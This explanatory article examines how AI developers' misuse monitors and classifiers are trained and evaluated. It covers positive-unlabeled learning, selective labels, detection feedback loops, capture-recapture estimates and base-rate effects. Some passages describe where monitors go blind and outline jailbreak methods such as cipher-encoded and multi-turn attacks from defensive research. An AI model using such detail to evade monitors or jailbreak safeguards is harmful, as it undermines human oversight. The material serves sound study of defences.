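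| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Measured precision | 20% | 100% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| Measured recall | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 100% | 20% |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are misuse, and recall is the share of misuse that the classifier flags. If the test treats unconfirmed accounts as benign, it counts the 80 attackers that only classifier A caught as false positives. A developer who trusted the test would choose classifier B and keep missing those 80 attackers.

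In their survey, Bekker and Davis explain that if confirmed cases are a random sample of all misuse, a developer can estimate recall from them but not precision. As a substitute, they describe dividing recall squared by the share of accounts flagged. That gives 1/0.01, or 100, for classifier A and 1/0.002, or 500, for classifier B. The wrong classifier again scores higher, because this measure also assumes that the confirmed cases are a random sample.

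*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct the usual performance measures when the base rate is known. In the example, the base rate is 1%, and precision equals the base rate times recall divided by the share flagged. This gives 0.01 × 1/0.01, or 100%, for classifier A, which is correct, and 0.01 × 1/0.002, or 500%, for classifier B. Precision can't exceed 100%, so the developer learns that the confirmed cases are not a random sample of misuse. A less extreme bias could produce a wrong but believable precision, which would not alert the developer to the problem.

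*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many of these methods are tuned using verified negatives. A developer with a large, representative set of verified negatives would have little need for the methods, and a developer with none may get worse results than the published ones.

The most direct remedy is to investigate flagged accounts before counting them as errors. To compare two classifiers fairly, investigators should examine a random sample of the accounts that either one flagged, without knowing which classifier flagged them. They also need to examine a sample of accounts that neither one flagged, to find misuse that both missed.

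Researchers can also search for missed cases. Singh and colleagues took 336 image posts that Bluesky had labelled and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Bluesky's published moderation rules flagged 47 of these similar posts. The researchers examined the other 289 and judged 36 unsafe. A test based on Bluesky's own labels would have counted it as an error each time a classifier flagged one of those 36.

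*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applies this idea in a test called ModerationBench. It has four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts: random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, unmoderated posts that closely resemble those, and posts from verified organisations, where harmful content should be rare. A comparable test for AI misuse could include unconfirmed accounts that resemble confirmed ones, if investigators labelled them afresh. Investigators would find more misuse of familiar kinds this way, but they would learn little about kinds unlike those already confirmed.

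In the Greek tax study, the authority had already re-inspected two of the model's six highest-ranked firms, independently of the research, and found that both had broken the rules. It selected the other four for inspection. Two re-inspected firms are too few to measure the model's precision, but a test that treated firms without confirmed fraud as honest would have counted both as false alarms.

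## Labels that depend on what was detected, and the blind spots they reinforce

The example of kinds A and B used assumed detection rates of 50% for one kind of misuse and 2% for the other. In practice, detection rates depend on what a developer's monitors look for, which alerts its investigators have time to open, and which findings it keeps. If the developer then retrains its monitors on the confirmed cases, the same choices affect what it finds next.

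### From misuse to a label

An act of misuse produces a label only if four things happen. An alert or a tip has to point to it, an investigator has to find time for it, the evidence has to be good enough, and someone has to record or publish the finding in a form that engineers can use. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it, gives the detection propensity. Here are invented figures for two kinds of misuse:

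| Step | Writing malware | Recruiting informants |
|---|---|---|
| An alert or tip points to it | 60% | 30% |
| An investigator opens the case | 50% | 40% |
| The evidence is good enough | 80% | 50% |
| Someone records it usably | 50% | 20% |
| All four | 12% | 1.2% |

Each step favours malware over recruitment by a factor of at most two and a half, but together the steps favour it by a factor of ten. Even if malware and recruitment cases were equally common, the training data would contain ten malware cases for every recruitment case.

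The 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study went through filters like these. Guru and colleagues started from accounts that automated safeguards and investigators had caught in malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They kept only the accounts they knew enough about to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They extracted a total of 13,873 observations of malicious activity from summaries of these accounts.

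Choosing well-documented accounts can change the results. In the study, 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Attackers may prefer it, but an agent that runs commands probably also leaves a fuller record than a chat about a few lines of code, which would make its users more likely to qualify for the study. The ScopeCreep developer used each account for one conversation, which would seldom have contained enough to map.

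The ATT&CK catalogue also limits what the labels can record. Every observation fitted an existing category, but there is no category for what made the most dangerous actor, GTG-1002, dangerous. GTG-1002 ran a spying campaign in which Claude Code carried out many stages of the attack by itself. It used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk actors, but differed from them in how it had the AI chain the techniques together. A classifier trained only on technique labels could not learn that difference. Anthropic's investigators spotted it because they knew the case well, and the company is now developing separate signals for this kind of orchestration.

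Anthropic further filtered the cases in its September 2026 report by publishing only the most notable and novel ones. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), none involved its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says that it found no malicious cyber activity on these models, and that safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the lack of cases, but a developer that missed all such misuse would also have no confirmed cases, so their absence doesn't justify labeling cyber activity on these models as benign.

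### A risk score that uses the company's own classifiers

Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 actors a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers the actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how much the product allows the actor to automate.
- Impact, up to 30 points, covers actual or potential consequences.

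Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them so that an actor with working malware and no known victim still gets a high score. An actor with 30, 25 and 0 points scores 55, where multiplication would give zero. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a high score is not a harm label.

Some of the impact points come from Anthropic's own safety classifiers, and Claude grades the actors' technical skill. If the classifiers underrate a type of attack, the actors who use it get lower scores. Anthropic then expanded its classifiers and probes to catch techniques associated with high scores. It is therefore less likely to improve its classifiers for the attacks they already underrate.

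The effect may be small, because the classifiers supply only part of the 30 impact points and investigators add their own assessments. When the researchers left technical skill out of the score, the ranking of the 832 actors hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). Repeating that test without the classifiers' contribution would show how much the ranking depends on them.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and they concede that better detection may have contributed. To see how much detection would have to improve to explain the whole rise, suppose that each half-year had 1,000 low-risk actors and 500 riskier ones. In the first half, the developer confirms 20% of each group, or 200 and 100, so a third of the confirmed actors are in the riskier group. In the second half, it still confirms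 20% of the low-risk actors but 51% of the riskier ones. That gives 200 and 255, so the riskier share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

Better detection could explain the whole rise only if the detection rate for riskier actors grew about two and a half times relative to the rate for the others. That is a large change for six months, so at least part of the rise is probably real. The researchers also point to techniques that became more common, such as listing the accounts on a network the attacker has entered (up 8.9%). That figure comes from the same confirmed accounts, so better detection could have raised it too, which makes it weaker support than it seems.

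### Selective labels and verification bias

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. Researchers can see whether a defendant came back to court only if the judge released that person before trial, so the labels cover only released defendants. The judge may also have relied on things that no dataset records, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom. As D'Amour (2025) puts it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system come from the system people want to improve.

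An investigator who decides which accounts to open also determines which outcomes are observed, as a judge does when deciding which defendants to jail. The problem is worse with accounts because engineers often label the unopened ones "benign", whereas researchers leave a jailed defendant's outcome blank.

Doctors have known a version of the problem for decades under the name verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than patients who test negative. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

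| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among those who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors took biopsies from only a tenth of the people with normal scans. If the other nine-tenths had cancer at the same rate, 50 people with normal scans had cancer, compared with about 67 people with abnormal scans. The scan's real sensitivity would then be 67/117, or 57%.

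If a developer's investigators mostly open accounts that the monitor has flagged, they will rarely find misuse that the monitor missed. The developer will therefore believe that the monitor's recall (called sensitivity in medicine) is nearly perfect.

The correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when doctors find few cancers among people with normal results, as is usual in screening. Misuse monitors usually have the same problem, since investigators seldom review accounts with low scores.

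### How selection can reverse a warning sign

Selection can exaggerate a monitor's recall. Worse, it can make a model rank people in the wrong order, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*.

One study examined electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors need an invasive test to confirm one group of heart conditions. They order it for many patients whose ECG looks bad, but rarely for those whose ECG looks normal unless they have another strong reason, such as worrying symptoms or blood tests. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model trained on them that sees only the ECG learns to treat normal ones as dangerous.

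Three models trained on tested patients predicted well which of them would need a stent or bypass surgery, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then checked the models' scores for untested patients against deaths, heart attacks and similar events in the next 30 days, and the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than random guessing. Another model learned to predict unstable angina, a condition that can leave the ECG normal. Among the tenth of untested patients it rated safest, 34.3% had such an event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk. These events are an imperfect sign of missed heart disease, but two other outcome measures gave similar results.

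The same thing could happen with misuse. Suppose 1,000 accounts look suspicious and 500 of them involve misuse, while 10,000 look ordinary and 100 of them involve misuse. Investigators open every suspicious account. They open only 50 of the ordinary ones, each after an outside tip, and confirm misuse in 45. A classifier trained only on the opened accounts would give suspicious accounts a 50% probability of misuse and ordinary ones 90%. But only 55 of the 9,950 unopened ordinary accounts, or about 0.6%, involve misuse.

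Counting the unopened accounts as benign would prevent the reversal but mislabel those 55. Engineers can avoid both errors by giving the classifier the information that led investigators to the account, such as the tip. Schubert and colleagues likewise recommend adding symptoms and blood tests to the model's inputs, or choosing a condition that is visible on the ECG.

### The loop

So far the selection has happened once. A developer that keeps retraining its monitor repeats it in every round:

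1. The monitor scores accounts.
2. Investigators open the accounts with the highest scores.
3. They confirm misuse in some of them, and engineers add these cases to the training data.
4. Engineers retrain the monitor, which now gives higher scores to accounts like the confirmed ones.
5. The new scores direct the investigators' next round of work.

Researchers have studied this loop most closely in policing. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. They compared drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly.

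Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on these records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. They then added feedback by raising the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the new records back into it. Its forecasts increasingly concentrated on the places it had already targeted.

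The Markup (2021), a news outlet that later investigated PredPol, points out that this study did not use any predictions the company had made for police. Other critics objected that people don't always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, since even records that were representative at first would stop being so once the algorithm started to direct patrols. This seems right about the mechanism, but the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how strong the effect would have been in Oakland.

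#### An urn that forgets half the city

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically, using an urn with a red ball for every recorded crime in area A and a black ball for every recorded crime in area B. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the only police officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

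If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which follows a Beta distribution set by the starting numbers of red and black balls. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The officer could patrol forever without learning that the areas are equally dangerous.

If the rates differ at all, the share of visits going to the area with more crime tends to 100%. This happens even with crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, when the right share for B is about 52%. With rates this close, though, the shift is very slow. If both areas start with equal numbers of records, A's would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before B received 90% of the visits. The shift is much faster if old records expire, because new ones then count for more.

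Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, using the version of the urn model in which records expire. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share in the model rose to 100%.

They also let residents report crimes, whether or not an officer was there. When their formula weights residents' reports and officers' finds equally, it gives the first area a share of about 60%. That is close to the right answer, but the result assumes that residents' reports in both areas reflect the true crime rates.

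#### A worked loop with two kinds of misuse

Suppose two kinds of AI misuse are equally common, but the first confirmed cases happen to split 60 to 40. Investigators can review 100 accounts each round, and half of those they review turn out to involve misuse, whichever kind they look for.

One developer divides its investigators between the two kinds in proportion to their confirmed cases, which start at 60 and 40. In the first round, the investigators review 60 accounts of the first kind and 40 of the second, and confirm 30 and 20 cases. The totals are now 90 and 60, so the split is still 60% to 40%. Another developer always investigates the kind its monitor scores highest, which is the kind with more confirmed cases.

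| After round | Dividing in proportion | Always the top-scored kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
| 1 | 90 and 60 (60%) | 110 and 40 (73%) |
| 2 | 120 and 80 (60%) | 160 and 40 (80%) |
| 10 | 360 and 240 (60%) | 560 and 40 (93%) |

The first developer never corrects its accidental split. In practice, the split would shift a little by chance, but not systematically towards 50%. In the second developer's data, the share of one kind approaches 100%, and reaches it immediately if the developer retrains only on the latest round.

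Either developer could discover the problem by recording the investigations that found nothing. The first would see that 30 of 60 investigations succeeded for one kind and 20 of 40 for the other, a success rate of 50% for both. The developer cannot calculate these rates from the confirmed cases alone, because they leave out the accounts that were investigated and cleared.

Bans may slow the loop in practice. As investigators remove accounts of the first kind, the remaining ones become harder to find and the success rate falls, which gives a developer that tracks this rate a reason to look elsewhere. This effect is weak where banned users return within days.

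### Known material finds more of itself

Anthropic's child-safety figures show how previously confirmed material can dominate new findings. Besides the 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026 that came from matching files' digital fingerprints (hashes), 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. (The three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total that Anthropic gives.)

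Hash matching finds only copies of files that someone has already confirmed, so a model could learn little about new material from a match. Once someone confirms a new file and adds its hash to a shared list, later copies also count as known. If a classifier were trained on all of these reports in the proportions in which they occur, its training data would contain about six known files for every new one.

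The true proportions may be quite different, in either direction, because the published figures are consistent with a wide range of detection rates. If hash matching catches 95% of known material, users uploaded about 13,300 known files. If the classifier catches 80% of new material, they uploaded about 2,500 new files, far fewer than the known ones. If it catches only 10%, they uploaded about 20,000 new files, and new material is more common than known material.

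### Signs of the loop in language-model monitors

No published study appears to have followed a developer's misuse monitor through several rounds of retraining, so nobody outside the companies knows how strong the feedback loop is in these monitors, but work from 2026 documents several parts of the loop.

Some of the data used to test language-model judges include only cases that other models had already flagged. *AICompanionBench* (2026) began with 43,851 conversations between people and AI companions. A person inspected only 2,295 of them, all of which at least four of six screening models had called unsafe. The annotator later reviewed the labels with access to the models' predictions. If all six models overlook some kind of harm, the test set contains no examples of it, and a new judge that also overlooks it doesn't get a lower score.

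A shared weakness can also affect every stage of a moderation system. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models that generate training labels, detect abuse and summarise the evidence for human reviewers. If one model, or several similar ones, did all three jobs, reviewers might never see the abuse that the first stage missed.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studied AI judges that check other models' work and found that automatically revising work based on a judge's imprecise reports can leave it worse than not revising it. The results over several rounds suggest that the damage grows with the degree of automation. The paper recommends checking each repair with an instrument outside the revision loop. The study was not about misuse, but a developer that retrains a monitor on the monitor's own alerts, without investigators checking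 them first, would be taking a similar risk.

A classifier's own statistics don't show what it misses. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that harm a safety classifier misses is counted as ordinary traffic and doesn't change the number of blocked items. Counts of bans or confirmed cases have the same limitation, so a developer can't tell from a steady count whether misuse is steady or has moved to a kind that its monitor doesn't detect.

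### Breaking the loop

#### Random audits

A random audit helps estimate the detection rate. It also breaks the feedback loop, because it selects accounts by chance rather than by what the monitor flags. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who visited a random area each day would learn the true crime rates.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a random audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A safety classifier screens Ash's conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In the audit, a language model judged the conversations, and clinicians reviewed those that it had flagged and the classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash had given crisis information in 77 of them.

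In this check, clinicians saw only what the judge had flagged, so they could not find cases it had missed. The researchers therefore drew 600 of the conversations at random, and clinicians reviewed them without knowing the judge's verdicts. They found six cases, all of which the judge had caught, and Ash had given crisis information in every one.

That is reassuring, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall runs from 54% to 100%. For failures to give crisis information, the researchers use the "rule of three". If *n* random checks find no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. With 600 checks, that limit is 0.5%, which would still allow up to 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, where the filtered review had found three.

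If one conversation in 10,000 involved misuse, a random sample of 600 would have only a 6% chance of containing any. A developer can improve the odds by sampling more heavily just below its alert threshold, as Stamatis and colleagues also did. They checked 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of four runs, and found no failures. Sampling near the threshold helps find cases that look slightly suspicious, but not those that look entirely ordinary. For example, one Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the classifier did not flag it when the user later wrote only in the code.

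#### Planted test cases

A developer can have its own staff run simulated misuse through ordinary accounts without warning the investigators. If the staff run 20 operations and the investigators find five, the detection rate for operations like those is about 25%. Unlike an audit, this method works no matter how rare real misuse is.

Sandoval and Topcu did something similar with safety classifiers. They built a second detector that uses a classifier's internal activity to estimate how often its verdicts are wrong. They then added ten kinds of harmful content that this detector had not seen in training. It raised an alarm for all ten, typically when the new content had reached 11.5% of traffic. A real operation would usually be a far smaller share of a large developer's traffic. After an alarm, they labelled a fresh sample of traffic and retrained the detector, which restored its earlier performance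 in 79 of 100 trials.

Planted cases test a monitor only on the misuse that the testers thought to imitate. Testers who read the same threat reports as the investigators will tend to plant the kinds of misuse that the monitor already detects.

#### Outside tips

Tips can reveal misuse that the developer's monitor would never have flagged, as when a lead from WhatsApp exposed the scam network in Cambodia. They are like the residents' reports in the urn model, which brought the split of patrols close to the right one but did not fully correct it.

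Tips also cover some kinds of misuse better than others. Lum and Isaac note that people report more crime in places where they trust the police. A social-media company will notice scams and propaganda on its platform, but it cannot see someone planning a laboratory experiment. A developer that relied on tips to correct its monitor would therefore fix the monitor's weaknesses with public kinds of misuse but not with private ones.

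#### Weighting by detection propensity

Ensign and colleagues propose giving a detected crime less weight the more attention its area received. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police discard 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If the two areas are equally dangerous, police might find nine crimes in A for every one in B, and after the discarding each area contributes 0.9. In a simulated year with PredPol's algorithm, this correction kept the forecasts around the correct ratio, while the uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly.

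In the 60-to-40 example, the developer would divide the number of new cases of each kind by that kind's share of the investigations, which gives 30/0.6 and 20/0.4, or 50 for both. The method fails for a kind of misuse that nobody investigates, because there are no cases to weight and the share is zero. Every case must have some chance of being selected, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition is rarely reasonable under selective labels. Experts consistently pass over cases that seem obvious to them, so those cases never get a label.

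The weights also have to reflect everything that influenced the selection. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, the ranking stayed reversed when the weights were based only on the model's inputs. Weights based on the true selection probabilities, which used information missing from those inputs, corrected the ranking. Developers who want to use this method should therefore have investigators record why they opened each account.

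#### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Developers could use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of misuse cases, because companies such as Anthropic find cases both with their own tools and through outside sources.

Suppose that a developer's monitors find 200 operations in a year, outsiders report 50, and 10 are on both lists. The monitors found 10 of the 50 that outsiders reported, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all operations, the total is

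*N* = (200 × 50)/10 = 1,000.

The two lists together contain 240 different operations, so about 760 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 10. An overlap of 6 would give 1,667 operations, and 14 would give 714. Investigators also have to recognise when both lists contain the same operation under different names, and each match they miss inflates the estimate.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the two routes are independent. Monitors and outsiders probably both notice careless, noisy operations more easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Sharing information has the same effect. If the developer had told its partners about five of the 10 matched operations, only 45 tips and five matches are independent, and the estimate rises from 1,000 operations to 1,800.

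Even if the second route is independent, the estimate covers only operations that both routes had some chance of finding. If another 4,000 operations were invisible to both monitors and outsiders, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 1,000. A developer should therefore treat the figure as a rough minimum. An estimate of 760 missed operations is still strong evidence against labelling all unconfirmed traffic "benign".

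## How few confirmed cases there are, and what can be learned from few

The public record is much smaller than the 240 known operations the developer had in the capture–recapture example. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* still gave the total as more than 40 in August 2026. Since October 2025, OpenAI has added a set of case studies in February 2026, two Chinese campaigns in June, a Russian one in August and the two "false front" operations in October, so the true total is probably around 50. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* puts the number of influence operations at 30. That would leave roughly 20 cases for everything else, including malware, scams and surveillance.

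Anthropic's September 2026 report includes six cases of conventional weapons work and five in biology. It describes the biological cases as examples from a wider range of activity, so developers evidently hold more cases than they publish. Larger datasets contain less detail about each case. The study of 832 accounts records attackers' techniques, and Anthropic gives no reasons for its 11.4 million bans.

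The confirmed cases are very few compared with the volume of use. People use ChatGPT millions of times a month just to check whether a message is a scam.

### Two million messages from one scam

Counting messages instead of operations makes the data look plentiful. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, this one operation used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real users talked to them.

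But the studio gave all these personas much the same instructions: never admit to being automated, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and move each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. An engineer who has read a few hundred of the messages will therefore learn little from reading a million more.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the "design effect". Suppose that a sample consists of groups of *m* items each, and that any two items in the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sample's average is then larger than it would be for independent items by a factor of

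1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The 1 in the design effect is an item's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the other *m* − 1 items in its group. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. It equals the number of items when ρ is 0 and the number of groups when ρ is 1.

If 50 operations each contribute 1,000 conversations and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9, so the 50,000 conversations carry about as much information as 496 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many conversations from the same operations raises that effective sample size only to just under 500, the limit set by 50/ρ. Adding 50 more operations with 1,000 conversations each would double it. At the same ρ, the 2.36 million dating-app messages carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

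The value of 0.1 is an assumption. Strictly speaking, the formula applies to averages, such as the share of misuse that a classifier catches. It is only a guide for training, though the direction of the effect it predicts is surely right.

Operations also vary widely in size. If engineers pooled the dating-app messages with 1,000 messages from each of 49 other operations, 98% of their misuse examples would come from one scam. They can avoid this by capping the number of examples per operation or by giving every operation the same total weight. Weighting by account would not help, because one operation can use many accounts. A campaign to copy Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak.

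### Testing on operations the classifier has never seen

The same clustering can ruin a test. Engineers normally hold back some of their labelled examples, say 20%, and test the classifier on those. If they choose the 20% at random from all conversations, a test conversation will usually come from an operation that also appears in the training data. When an operation has five conversations and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

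If conversations from one operation appear in both the training data and the test set, a classifier can pass the test by recognising that operation. For example, a group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones repeatedly used one coordinate in Ukraine's Donetsk region as their demonstration target. A classifier that had memorised the coordinate would do very well on the group's other conversations but might miss the next drone swarm operation entirely. To test whether it has learned anything more general, engineers have to keep each operation's conversations together, in either the training data or the test set.

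Splitting by account is not enough, because the ScopeCreep developer used a new account for every conversation. Such a split would train the classifier on one version of the malware and test it on the next.

Even two companies' case files can overlap. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Other links are uncertain. In June 2026, OpenAI noticed that an X account posting cartoons from the Chinese tariff campaign had also shared images used by an earlier operation, but it did not consider this enough to connect the two. When dividing cases into training and test sets, it is safer to keep possibly linked cases in the same set, because splitting one operation across both can inflate the test result, while grouping unrelated operations loses only a little data.

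Anthropic's researchers followed a similar rule when they tested classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) whose work was never used for training. A classifier therefore can't pass by recognising the habits of a tester it was trained on, though two testers can still share a method.

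A proper split also shows how little evidence there is. If a developer with 50 operations holds ten back from training and the classifier catches eight of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. The developer can narrow the interval by doing this five times, with a different ten held back each time, so that every operation is tested once. Catching 40 of the 50 gives an interval of about 66% to 90%, which is still wide.

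### Why most alerts are wrong

Misuse is also rare in the traffic that a classifier has to screen. Let π be the base rate, *t* the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of benign conversations that it flags. The share of alerts that are right is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, and the classifier catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 cases of misuse and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign conversations. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 alerts, or 8%, are correct.

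Catching every case would raise that figure only to 9%. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that such software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The base-rate fallacy here is to assume that an alert is probably right because 99.9% of benign traffic passes without one.

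#### Rates from deployed classifiers

Published figures for deployed systems are mostly flag rates, which count correct and mistaken flags together. Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers for weapons-related questions, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The successor that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of queries.

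A flag rate still limits the share of flags that can be correct. If a classifier flagged 0.05% of queries, and one query in 10,000 were the kind of misuse it looks for, at most a fifth of its flags would be correct, even if it caught every case. Attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction are probably much rarer than that. If they made up one query in a million, at most one flag in 500 would be correct.

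The newer system has two stages, which reduce the problem but don't remove it. A probe that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. If the probe misses almost no misuse, a base rate of one in 10,000 becomes about one in 550 in the traffic that reaches the stronger classifier. That classifier still has to clear about 99% of this traffic as harmless.

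Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that it said would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards covered several subjects and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Requests that triggered them went to a less capable model instead of being refused, so false alarms disrupted users less. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Without the starting rate, people outside the company can't use that figure to calculate what share of alerts are correct.

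### Correcting for a training set with too much misuse

Engineers rarely train on traffic in its natural proportions. At a misuse rate of one in 10,000, a set of 50,000 conversations would contain about five cases, which is too few to learn from. Engineers therefore use all the misuse they have and only a small sample of benign traffic. As in the HTTPS example, the classifier's scores are then far too high for real traffic.

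King and Zeng gave a simple remedy in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), written for political scientists who study events such as wars. Logistic regression, a basic kind of classifier, adds up the evidence on a scale of log odds:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of misuse, each *x* is a feature of the conversation, and β₀, the intercept, is the starting point before any evidence comes in. Having too much misuse in the training set shifts only the starting point. If τ is the true base rate and ȳ is the share of misuse in the training set, the corrected intercept is

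β₀ − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))].

Suppose half of the training set is misuse and the true rate is one in 10,000. The correction subtracts ln 9,999, or about 9.21, from the log-odds. A conversation that scored 0.99 had odds of 99 to 1. Its corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, so its probability of misuse is about 1%. A conversation would need an original score of 0.9999 to reach a corrected probability of 50%.

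The correction also applies to the HTTPS example, in which engineers kept every malicious request but only one in 10,000 legitimate ones. This made the odds 10,000 times too high, and dividing them by 10,000 changes the score from 0.99 to 0.01. The same adjustment works for a neural network whose scores match the frequencies in its training data.

This correction requires the true base rate, which developers mostly don't know. If the rate were one in 1,000, the conversation that scored 0.99 would have a 9% probability of misuse instead of 1%. The correction also assumes, as dividing by a single detection rate does, that the confirmed cases are a random sample of all misuse.

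Developers who only need a threshold don't have to estimate how probable misuse is at a given score. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for several of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT queries. This limits how many people the classifier inconveniences.

### Making many examples out of one

When confirmed cases are scarce, a language model can write more examples like them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six ways of jailbreaking a model, including writing the harmful request in a cipher and leading the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns.

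For each method, the researchers took one successful attack and had a language model summarise how it worked, then write imitations of it aimed at other harmful goals. They made 1,000 attempts per method and used the results, together with harmless queries, to fine-tune a small classifier that screened requests to three models, including GPT-4o.

They then tried new attacks. The success rate fell by 99.6% on average for attacks that used the version of the method in the training data, and by 93.6% for attacks that used an altered version. For example, the cipher attacks in training used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the altered ones used Morse code. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, though the researchers suspect that training on WildChat, which also supplied the test queries, helped keep the increase small.

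Across both kinds of attack, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% succeeded when it had the full set of imitations. The researchers had repeated the originals until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number.

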